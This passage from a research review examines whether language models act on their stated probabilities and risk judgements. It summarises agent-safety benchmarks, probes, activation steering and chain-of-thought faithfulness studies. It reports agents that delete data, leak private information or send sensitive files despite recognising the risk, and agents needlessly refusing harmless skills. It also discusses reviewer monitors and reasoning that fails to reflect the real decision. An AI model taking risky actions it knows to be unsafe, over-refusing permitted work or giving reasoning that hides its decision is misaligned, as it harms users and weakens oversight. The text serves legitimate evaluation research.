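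Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted threshold with the instructed one for three models of different strength and found that thresholds were misplaced. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was closest to its instructions. The weaker models were further off, and their thresholds depended on how the prompt described the decision. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing. Smolin and Wilder note that this isn't necessarily a mistake, because risk aversion could explain it.

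Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked out how much of the loss from a bad decision comes from the stated estimate and how much from failing to act on it. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, and the loss is 2 for a needless treatment and 8 for a missed illness. Treatment is the better choice when the chance of illness is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, so the doctor should treat this patient. Treating has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is 1 more.

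| Stated probability | Choice | Cost of the wrong estimate | Cost of not following the estimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Don't treat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | Don't treat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | Treat | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model chooses better than its stated probability would suggest. This can happen if it uses a different estimate when it chooses.

Sun, Wang and colleagues used artificial data with known probabilities to test whether models act on their own estimates. On the simplest data, GPT-5.5 made no consequential errors when it could reason at moderate length. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its estimates, and it chose correctly only 87–90% of the time even when the prompt supplied the probability. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar loss in games, where models earned less than they would have by responding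 optimally to their own stated beliefs.

Models may also apply their own thresholds to a task. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues, another 2026 paper by Yamin and co-authors found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. A model with a fixed preference for answering would behave much like the model in the 100-question example.

In Pal and colleagues' search experiment, some models' confidence barely predicted when they would search. Moving a threshold can't fix that, so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain every mismatch between confidence and action.

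A model's stated probabilities can also predict its choices well without predicting the dangers well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested this with short factual questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence distinguished the questions it would answer from those it would decline with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.60. Stated confidence may partly reflect how ready the model is to answer, just as people's ratings of concern may partly reflect how ready they are to act.

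As in Sun, Min and colleagues' study, an apparent difference in caution may just reflect how a model uses the scale. Suppose a model is told to screen patients at 20% risk. If it says 40% for patients it treats as having a 20% risk, it will seem to wait until 40%. Smolin and Wilder tie the scale of z to the stated probabilities, so their fitted thresholds can't distinguish a difference in caution from a difference in how the model uses the scale. The distortion can be large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four answers, of which only one could be right. The four numbers should total 100%, but their total averaged roughly 198–315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and 135–243% when it presented them as a user's.

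### Newer models, framing and wording

The studies probably disagree partly because their models came from different generations. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were from 2026, while Pal and colleagues' models were from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder's models generally became more predictable as they became more capable. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models that did better on the task also tended to act more consistently, with an average correlation of 0.51.

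Progress has not been uniform, though. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Claude models did improve. Differences between the tasks could also account for much of the apparent progress, because DeepSeek V3.2 is the only model in both Wang and colleagues' study and Smolin and Wilder's. In Wang and colleagues' test, its decisions matched its stated confidence 18% of the time when penalties were high.

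More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 on artificial data, but it didn't make models refuse when they should. In Wang and colleagues' test, the version of DeepSeek V3.2 that reasons at length matched its stated confidence even less often, at 12%. Two reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested did much better only when each step had its own prompt. One possible reason is that training has given models a habit of answering, and refusing goes against that habit while recommending that a patient be screened does not. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same probabilities and thresholds, and varying only whether the cautious choice is to refuse.

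The wording of the prompt matters more for some models than for others. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities a second time, telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards honesty. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Llama's answers changed substantially more.

Asking a model for its confidence can change what it does, but the size of the measured effect depends on how researchers measure confidence. In an experiment where users challenge a model's answer, Pal and colleagues told three open models to end their answers with a confidence percentage. Consistency rose by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by repeating the question and counting how often the answer stayed the same. It rose by only 0.01 when they used the probabilities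 the model assigned to its possible replies.

Sun, Wang and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, made better choices when it could see its own probability estimate. They asked for the estimate and then the choice, either in separate conversations or in the same one. The estimates were equally accurate either way, because the model gave them in response to the same prompt. A company that uses a model to make decisions could therefore benefit from asking for the estimate first, in the same conversation.

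Asking for a model's estimate and its choice in separate prompts creates some mismatches, because the model may reason its way to a different estimate each time. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Stated probabilities usually predicted a model's choices better when both followed the same reasoning. A model that seems to ignore its stated estimate may therefore be acting on a different one that it reached later.

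### Why prediction across prompts doesn't show causation

When a model states a probability in one prompt and makes a choice in another, the statement can't have caused the choice, because the prompt for the choice doesn't include it. Any correlation between them must have a common cause, such as a patient's record included in both prompts. The model may estimate the danger from the record and use that estimate for both answers, or it may produce each answer in a different way.

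A model's stated probability and its choice can still match when separate processes produce them, as happened with the households that had a family rule about water at the kerb. For example, a model might give older patients a higher probability of kidney disease and also follow a learned guideline to screen them. A single fitted belief would summarise both answers, but raising the model's estimate for a young patient wouldn't make it recommend screening. Smolin and Wilder accept this limit and describe their claim as one about prediction.

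Training experiments give some evidence that a model's stated probabilities and its choices can change somewhat independently. Sun, Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for accurate probabilities, and its probabilities improved much more than its choices when they asked for the two separately. When they rewarded it for good choices instead, its choices improved but its stated probabilities improved only slightly. They suggest that the model may have learned to choose directly from the evidence, without using its probability estimate.

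The same result could also arise if the choice does depend on an internal estimate. Rewarding good choices might have corrected the threshold but not the estimate, which would improve the choices without changing the stated probabilities. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the estimate, by intervening on the model's reasoning or internal activity, and see whether the choice changes too.

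## Risk recognition and risky action in language model agents

A language model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a computer's command line. The model writes an instruction for a tool, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next instruction. An agent can therefore take a dangerous action that a question-answering model could only recommend.

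Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. The agent finds two unfinished tasks, one about studying for a maths exam and one about preparing a presentation, and deletes them. A researcher can show a model the full record and ask whether it is risky. The researcher can also cut the record off before the deletions, let the model take over, and see whether it deletes the tasks or checks with the user first.

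*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models' knowledge of dangers with their actions as agents. In one example, Claude 3 Opus deleted both tasks without checking.

### Knowing, spotting and avoiding a risk

Tang and colleagues used ToolEmu, a simulator in which a language model generates the tools' responses, so no real files or money are at stake. They ran several agents on its 144 tasks and kept 328 records in which an agent did something risky. They turned each record into three tests.

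In the knowledge test, the model reads a short, general description of the situation and the action, and says whether there is a risk. In the identification test, it answers the same question about the detailed record. In the execution test, it takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. Another language model then scores the first model's actions from 0 (likely to cause severe harm) to 3 (almost no chance of harm), and only a 3 counts as a pass.

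| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

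Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have both identified the risk in the record and acted unsafely in at least 70% of cases (88.4 − 18.3). More capable models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a gap of 73 percentage points.

### How much of the gap is real?

Tang and colleagues chose the cases in a way that makes the agents look worse. They started with 934 runs and dropped the 410 (44%) in which the judge found no risky action. The execution test therefore covers only situations in which an agent had already taken a risky action. The 328 cases also come from at most 144 tasks, so a task in which agents often acted riskily could count several times. A fairer execution test would include every situation where a risky action was possible, whether or not an earlier agent had taken it.

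Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap in *PrivacyLens*, which did not select cases by whether agents had failed them. They built 493 cases from privacy laws, research and people's judgements about what should stay private. In one, an agent helping John email his manager learns from his calendar that he is looking for another job. When asked about sharing the private information, GPT-4 correctly objected in 98% of cases, but as an agent it leaked some of it in 26%. Claude 3 Sonnet objected in 99.8% and leaked in 38%, so nearly all its leaks were in cases where it had objected to sharing.

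Neither study included questions about safe cases, so neither measured false alarms. A model that called everything risky would have passed all of Tang and colleagues' knowledge and identification tests, and one that objected to all sharing would have scored 100% on Shao and colleagues' questions. GPT-4 didn't call everything risky, since it missed 40% of the risks in the detailed records.

The knowledge test may also have been too easy. One of its descriptions reads "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance", which states the mistake. A model given the detailed record has to notice that nobody checked the files. Part of the drop from 99% to 60–88% may therefore come from removing this hint.

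The strict pass mark explains only part of the low execution scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.27. The 18.3% of cases that scored 3 contribute 0.55 to this average, leaving 0.72 for the rest, so at most 36% of cases can have scored 2. Even if a 2 had counted as a pass, the model would have passed at most 54% of cases, well below the 88% of records in which it spotted the risk.

A more basic problem is that an agent can recognise a risk and reasonably take it. A model that thinks there is a 2% chance that the user will regret deleting the tasks can truthfully call the deletion risky and still reasonably go ahead, because the user asked for it and checking takes the user's time. The judge's instructions treat a risky action as unsafe unless the agent first gets the user's permission, which sets a low action threshold. Some agents that failed may have had a higher threshold, like the Parks.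 Tang and colleagues asked only whether a risk was present, so their results can't show how large the models thought it was.

A model can pass the identification test by finding one thing wrong with a finished record, but to pass the execution test it has to work out what to do and avoid risk at every step. An agent with an 80% chance of acting safely at each step would have only a 33% chance of getting through five independent steps safely.

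The model's role also changes, from an evaluator who has to look for risks in the identification test to an assistant with a job to finish in the execution test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. Tang and colleagues suggest that companies have done most of their safety training on conversations, and that its effects may not carry over fully to tool use. The gap between the two tests' results therefore isn't only a difference between what models say and what they do.

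### Prompting and reviewing the agent

In the original execution test, Tang and colleagues told agents only to complete the task. They also tried a safety prompt, which told agents to consider the risks at each step and get the user's permission before doing anything risky.

Their other remedy added two calls to the same model before the agent acted. One summarised the record in general terms, and the other reviewed the proposed action. If the review raised an objection, the agent tried again.

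| Model | Task only | Safety prompt | Summary and review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

In one case, a user wanted to send a record of Bitcoin trades to an accountant, but the contact file listed three addresses. GPT-4o mini picked one. When it reviewed this plan without a summary, it objected to the privacy risk and the dates of the trades, then corrected the dates and sent the email anyway. When the review included a summary, which stated that the agent had not asked the user to confirm anything, the reviewer objected to the missing consent and the agent asked the user to confirm the address.

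The models had no extra training between these tests, so ignorance of the dangers can't explain most of the original failures. A natural explanation is that the agents had the knowledge but did not use it. Similarly, a driver may know that an underpass floods in heavy rain and still drive into it because she is thinking about work. If someone asked her about the underpass before she left, she would take another road.

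The safety prompt reminded agents of what they knew, but it also instructed them to ask permission, in nearly the same words as the judge's instructions, and the reviewer had the same criteria. An agent that had already noticed the danger might have become safer only because it learned that it was supposed to ask. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell some agents only to list the dangers before acting, and others only to ask permission before risky actions.

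Other studies found smaller benefits. Shao and colleagues' privacy prompt reduced GPT-4's leak rate only from 26% to 25%, although it led stronger models to mention privacy more often in their reasoning. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety prompts reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% across four benchmarks.

Having a second model check an agent's actions does not always help much. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer while Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked its actions. The share of tasks Claude completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been going well.

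Tang and colleagues' results don't show how often their reviewer would interrupt harmless work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score rose from 0.99 to 1.45 out of 3 with review, so it wasn't just refusing to act. But that score came from the same 328 risky cases, where stopping to ask was usually the right answer.

### Having a warning and reading it

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, tested more directly whether it matters that an agent consults what is available to it. They studied skills, packages of instructions and code that people publish for agents to use. They collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and gave agents harmless tasks that involved these skills. The agents ran in an isolated sandbox where they couldn't do real damage.

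Liu and colleagues wrote a guide to dangerous skills and tested four models with it. In one condition, the guide was in the agent's folder and the agent could choose whether to open it. In another, the agent always received the guide's text before using the skill.

| | No guide | Guide in the folder | Guide in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, unsafe actions | 44% | 43% | 22% |
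| Claude Haiku 4.5, unsafe actions | 21% | 16% | 7% |
| Average of four models, unsafe actions | 34% | 31% | 18% |

Most of the benefit came from showing the agent the guide. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent looks up advice about a danger only if it already suspects one, but the risky skills looked useful.

They also tested 40 harmless skills. Agents were needlessly defensive about 2% of them when the guide was in the folder and 22% when it was in the prompt. So reading the guide made the agents more cautious about harmless skills as well as risky ones, and may not have helped them tell the two apart. As in Tang and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the advice with the test's risk categories in mind, so a general guide might help less.

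### Agents from 2026

Tang and colleagues' models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their pass rates are no guide to those of current agents. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They started from 157 existing records, which they chose by type of risk rather than because the tested models had failed on them. Each model read part of a record, wrote a thought and then chose the next action. Three language models judged whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe.

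This study also included safe versions of many cases. For example, a user asks an agent to create an account for the cryptocurrency Ethereum and email someone the account's private key, which would give that person control of the money. In the safe version, the user asks for the public address instead, which is harmless to share.

The five leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases where the request could not be carried out safely, and in 5–7% of cases where it could. When there was a safe way to do the task, refusals made up less than 3% of their safe responses, so the models did not achieve the lower rate by refusing everything.

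Shang and colleagues' figures also let readers calculate how often a model acted unsafely after recognising the risk. They counted a risk as recognised only if the model treated it as a reason for concern in its thought, since a model can mention a warning and then disregard it. The table covers cases with no safe way to carry out the request.

| Model | Recognised the risk | Unsafe when it did | Unsafe when it did not |
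| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 56% | 88% |

The large gap in Tang and colleagues' study doesn't describe leading models well, because they usually acted on a concern once they had written it down. Still, about half of Claude Opus 4.6's unsafe actions came after it had recognised the risk, so better recognition alone would not have prevented them.

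The labels for recognition are fairly unreliable. The judges agreed with people on 68% of a sample of thoughts, compared with 79% when judging whether actions were safe. Random labelling errors would make the link between recognition and safe action look weaker than it is.

The link also doesn't show that the thought made the action safer. A model already inclined to carry out a request may write a thought that leaves out the danger. When Shang and colleagues gave four models 150 cases without asking for a thought, the share of unsafe actions rose by between 0.6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 10.7 percentage points (Llama 3.3 70B). Writing a thought may help some models, but most of their safe behaviour didn't depend on it. Experiments that change the conclusions stated in a model's reasoning test the thought's effect more directly.

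Whether a model recognises a risk can also depend on what the user says. In one case, a user asked agents to check a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers for sensitive data before sending it to a marketing agency. Eight of nine models held off sending it. In another version, the user approved the sharing in advance, described the file as standard marketing information and said they would be unavailable. All nine models then sent the same file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned privacy laws before sending it, but most of the others repeated the user's description and no longer treated the data as a concern.

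Overall, 45 of 86 safe responses became unsafe when Shang and colleagues removed a chance for someone to review the action. Some would probably have changed anyway, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. But only 14 of 78 became unsafe when the researchers instead increased the number of people or things affected, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

### From simulations to real use

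Liu and colleagues' setup was the closest to real use, because they tested the commercial coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code with skills that anyone could download. They counted an agent as aware of a risk if it warned the user.

| Agent | Unsafe without a warning | Unsafe despite a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 17% | 3% |
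| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 8% |

Most unsafe actions came without a warning, even though Liu and colleagues had told every agent that skills might contain hidden risks. But an agent that noticed a danger and didn't mention it would count as unaware, so these figures may understate how often agents acted against their own assessment. Some of the warnings came only after the agent had acted.

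These tests used made-up users, passwords and outside services. None of the researchers in this section, including Liu and colleagues, paired a danger estimate with a later action in an agent's everyday work. They recorded only whether a model recognised a risk, and sometimes how fully, so their results can't show how the chance of acting changes as the estimated danger rises.

A company that runs agents could collect this evidence by having a separate copy of the model rate the danger of each proposed action from 0 to 100 before the agent acts, without showing the agent the rating. Most everyday actions are harmless, so the company would also learn how often the model rates harmless actions as dangerous.

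## Tests of whether a model's stated belief causes its action

A model that rates a plan as dangerous and then drops it may be responding to the danger, or something else in the prompt may have caused both the rating and the choice. To find out, researchers have to change the model's estimate of the danger, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. This is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can rewrite the reasoning a model has produced so far and, if its developer has published the model, read and overwrite the numbers it computes with.

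### Probes, text edits and activation edits

A language model turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that adjust it. These numbers are the model's activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 of them for each token at every layer.

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from activations. To build one for danger, a researcher could record a model's activations as it reads 1,000 plans, half of them dangerous, and fit

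P(dangerous) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe also works on new plans, the activations contain information about danger.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A researcher can cut this reasoning short, add a sentence to it, or replace it with reasoning about a different case, and then ask for the answer. These edits require no access to the model's activations.

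Researchers edit activations in two main ways. In steering, they average the activations for cases where the model did one thing, subtract the average for cases where it did another, and add the difference to the model's activations on a new case. In patching, they copy activations from one case into another.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the information affects what the model does. Suppose the Parks have a barometer in the hall that they never look at. A visitor could use it to predict storms, but tampering with it wouldn't make the Parks leave.

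A probe may also detect something other than what the researcher meant to measure. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models puzzles with several candidate answers. They recorded activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, then trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely better than the 19% expected from guessing.

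A probe could predict the answer in the model's conclusion 86% of the time one token before the model wrote it, but did no better than chance sixteen tokens before. A researcher who tested only the later position might conclude that the probe had detected a decision, when it could be detecting only the next word.

Han and colleagues found the opposite when Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions and the probe could use all the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed between the two tests, so comparing them doesn't show what reversed the result.

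### The belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used all three tools on gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid of walls and open squares. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The experiment concerns beliefs about where things are, since nothing in the grid is dangerous.

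To measure whether the model's moves fitted its beliefs, the researchers needed to estimate what it believed and what it wanted. They trained probes to read its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a "decoded belief", which gives a probability for each possible state of the game.

They inferred what the model wanted from its moves, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns a value to each state so that moves to more valuable states are more likely:

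P(move a) = e^v(a) / (sum of e^v over all four moves),

where v(a) is the value of the state that move a leads to. The method chooses the values that make the observed moves as likely as possible.

The belief–action gap is the average value of the best move under the decoded belief, minus the average value of the move the model made. A decoded belief might, for example, give a 60% chance that the agent is on square A and a 40% chance that it is on square B.

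| Move | Value if on A | Value if on B | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Right | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

Going up is the better move because it averages 3.8, while going right averages 3.4, a difference of 0.4. An agent that knew which square it was on would go up from A and right from B, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. Knowing the square would raise the average by 4.6 − 3.8 = 0.8. An agent that goes right therefore loses 1.2 in total, 0.4 from failing to act on its belief and 0.8 from not knowing the square.

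Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions. They compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make straight from the prompt.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

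The gap fell by over 40%, even though the decoded belief became less certain and less accurate. In states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without improving its beliefs about the grid.

### Why the two gaps are hard to compare

Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's own moves, separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are measured against different values. If the fitted values had been the same for every state, the gap would have been zero whatever the model did. A smaller gap can therefore reflect weaker fitted preferences as well as more consistent moves.

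The fitted values also predicted the moves poorly. In states left out of the fitting, they correctly predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A move can look inconsistent with the model's preferences because the estimate of those preferences is wrong. Scoring both sets of moves with one fixed set of values, such as the number of steps left to the goal, would make the comparison fairer.

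The decoded belief may also understate the information the model had after reasoning. The probes read only the last three tokens before the model named a direction. The model could still attend to the grid in its prompt, so it did not need to store its location in those tokens.

A separate test suggests that the activations contained useful information that the model's moves didn't reflect. In another grid, Okcu and colleagues used the same activations to fit values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45% to 96%. However, the model may not have used this information.

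### When the action changes but the report doesn't

Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. They stopped its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move. On average, it changed its preferred move six times before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they found a sentence committing to the move, the model had nearly always settled on it before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

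For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model at each point whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while these answers were available. In 14 of those cases (2.1%), at least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference changed from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

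This is evidence that corrections to those six beliefs rarely caused the changes. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in general. Certainty in an answer can fall from 95% to 60% while the answer stays correct, and none of the questions covered which route was shortest. A family might start packing because it has worked out that the only bridge will close at noon, while its answers about rain and the river's height stay the same.

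The reports did contain some information about what the model would do next. Adding them to a prediction based on the model's current preferences made it easier to tell when it was about to switch from a good choice to a bad one.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall but correctly reported in a separate prompt that the way was blocked. They selected these cases because the model had failed, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. The separate question may also have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked when it moved.

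### Inserted sentences and edited activations

To test whether the written reasoning affects the choice, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. When they forced a choice, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that had originally followed the reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for the grid.

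They also added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. The sentence's effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make.

| Probability of the eventual move | Model switched to the suggested move |
| --- | --- |
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
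| 85–95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the model was responding to what the sentence said, not just to an interruption.

But the inserted sentence named a move rather than a fact about the surroundings, such as a new wall or a locked door. The model may have followed it without changing its belief, just as the Parks might leave when a neighbour shouts "Leave now!" without changing their estimate of the flood. To test whether a belief causes the action, the sentence would have to change the belief and leave the choice of move to the model.

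The activation edits had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could measure how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Steering towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying in a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move, while copying in all the activations for those tokens produced it 21% of the time.

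These edits also targeted the choice of move, not the decoded belief about the grid. The edits may have failed because the researchers chose the wrong layer or direction, and they had no edit already known to work on this model for comparison. The failure therefore doesn't show that the activations were irrelevant.

### Steering a tool call

Activation edits worked better in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search engine, before or after it reasons about the choice. A simple probe predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance.

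They then steered two models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, steering reversed the decision in 11–79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A steering direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and did so. In its written reasoning, the model often justified a reversal like this instead of resisting it.

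The experiment shows that these activations can affect the action. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the steering direction while the model reasoned, so the result doesn't establish that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The early probe may also have picked up features of the prompt more than a decision. For example, if a user asks for music and the only available tool controls the volume, a tool call is unlikely, and a probe could learn to recognise such mismatches.

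The steering direction came from comparing cases where the model called a tool with cases where it didn't. It may therefore push the model directly towards calling a tool, without changing any belief about whether the tool would help.

### Reading the conclusion correctly

Researchers have to check that a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its action is real before looking for its cause. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and compared the decision in their written reasoning with the move they made. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions. When the model had to write its conclusion on a labelled line, the mismatch rate was 0.7%.

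Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the search program. When a reply mentioned two moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the program often picked the wrong one. It found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's replies, while the labelled line gave one in 95%, so the two inconsistency figures also cover different decisions.

The model wrote the labelled conclusion just before the move, in the same reply, so it only had to repeat that conclusion. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that a model's statements predict its actions this well in general.

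A larger gap remained between the reasoning and the conclusion. Wang asked the models to write down their chance of winning the hand, the pot odds, a rule for comparing the two, and their decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand divided by the size of the pot once that amount is added. If staying in costs 10 and the pot is 15, the pot odds are 10/25, or 40%. Under the threshold rule, staying in is then worthwhile on average if the chance of winning is above 40%.

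The prompt's rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 points above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Under the rule, it should have raised, but it called, explaining that its hand was only marginal.

Haiku broke the rule this way in 218 of its 1,928 readable decisions (11.3%). These made up 33.4% of the errors Wang could classify. The rest came from poor estimates of the chance of winning or from close calls. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplying the rule made up only 8.4% of classifiable errors.

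In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 cases, the rule called for a raise and Haiku chose a more cautious action. Wang takes this as evidence that hedging language overrode the calculation. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced the problem from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

The rule may explain some of this caution. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Many good players would check (stay in without betting). Whenever the rule requires a raise, any other action counts as cautious. Haiku had copied the rule from the prompt, so some of its departures may have been sensible poker.

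### When the reasoning comes after the decision

Researchers doubted written reasoning well before these experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant cues in a prompt could influence a model's answer without the model mentioning them in its explanation. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, reworded it and added mistakes to it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the size of the model.

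More recent studies try to find the point at which a model's reasoning stops affecting its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: using a probe, making the model answer early, and having another model read the text and identify the answer reached so far.

On questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the early answers could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the probe, the early answers and the reader of the text improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's rate of improvement exceeded the reader's by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning on the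 science questions lagged further behind the probe than DeepSeek-R1's did.

Even on easy questions, some of the reasoning reflected real changes of mind. R1 reconsidered or backtracked about half as often per step when the probe had been highly confident throughout. In one case, R1 favoured an answer that was correct for an older version of the programming language Python. When its reasoning reached the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

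In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also cut reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task, and 13–23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's.

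Okcu and colleagues found a more gradual process in the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but the studies selected their cases differently. Scalena and colleagues dropped cases where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 percentage points. This made a large jump more likely in the remaining cases.

They also tested whether the text after the boundary mattered, by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics.

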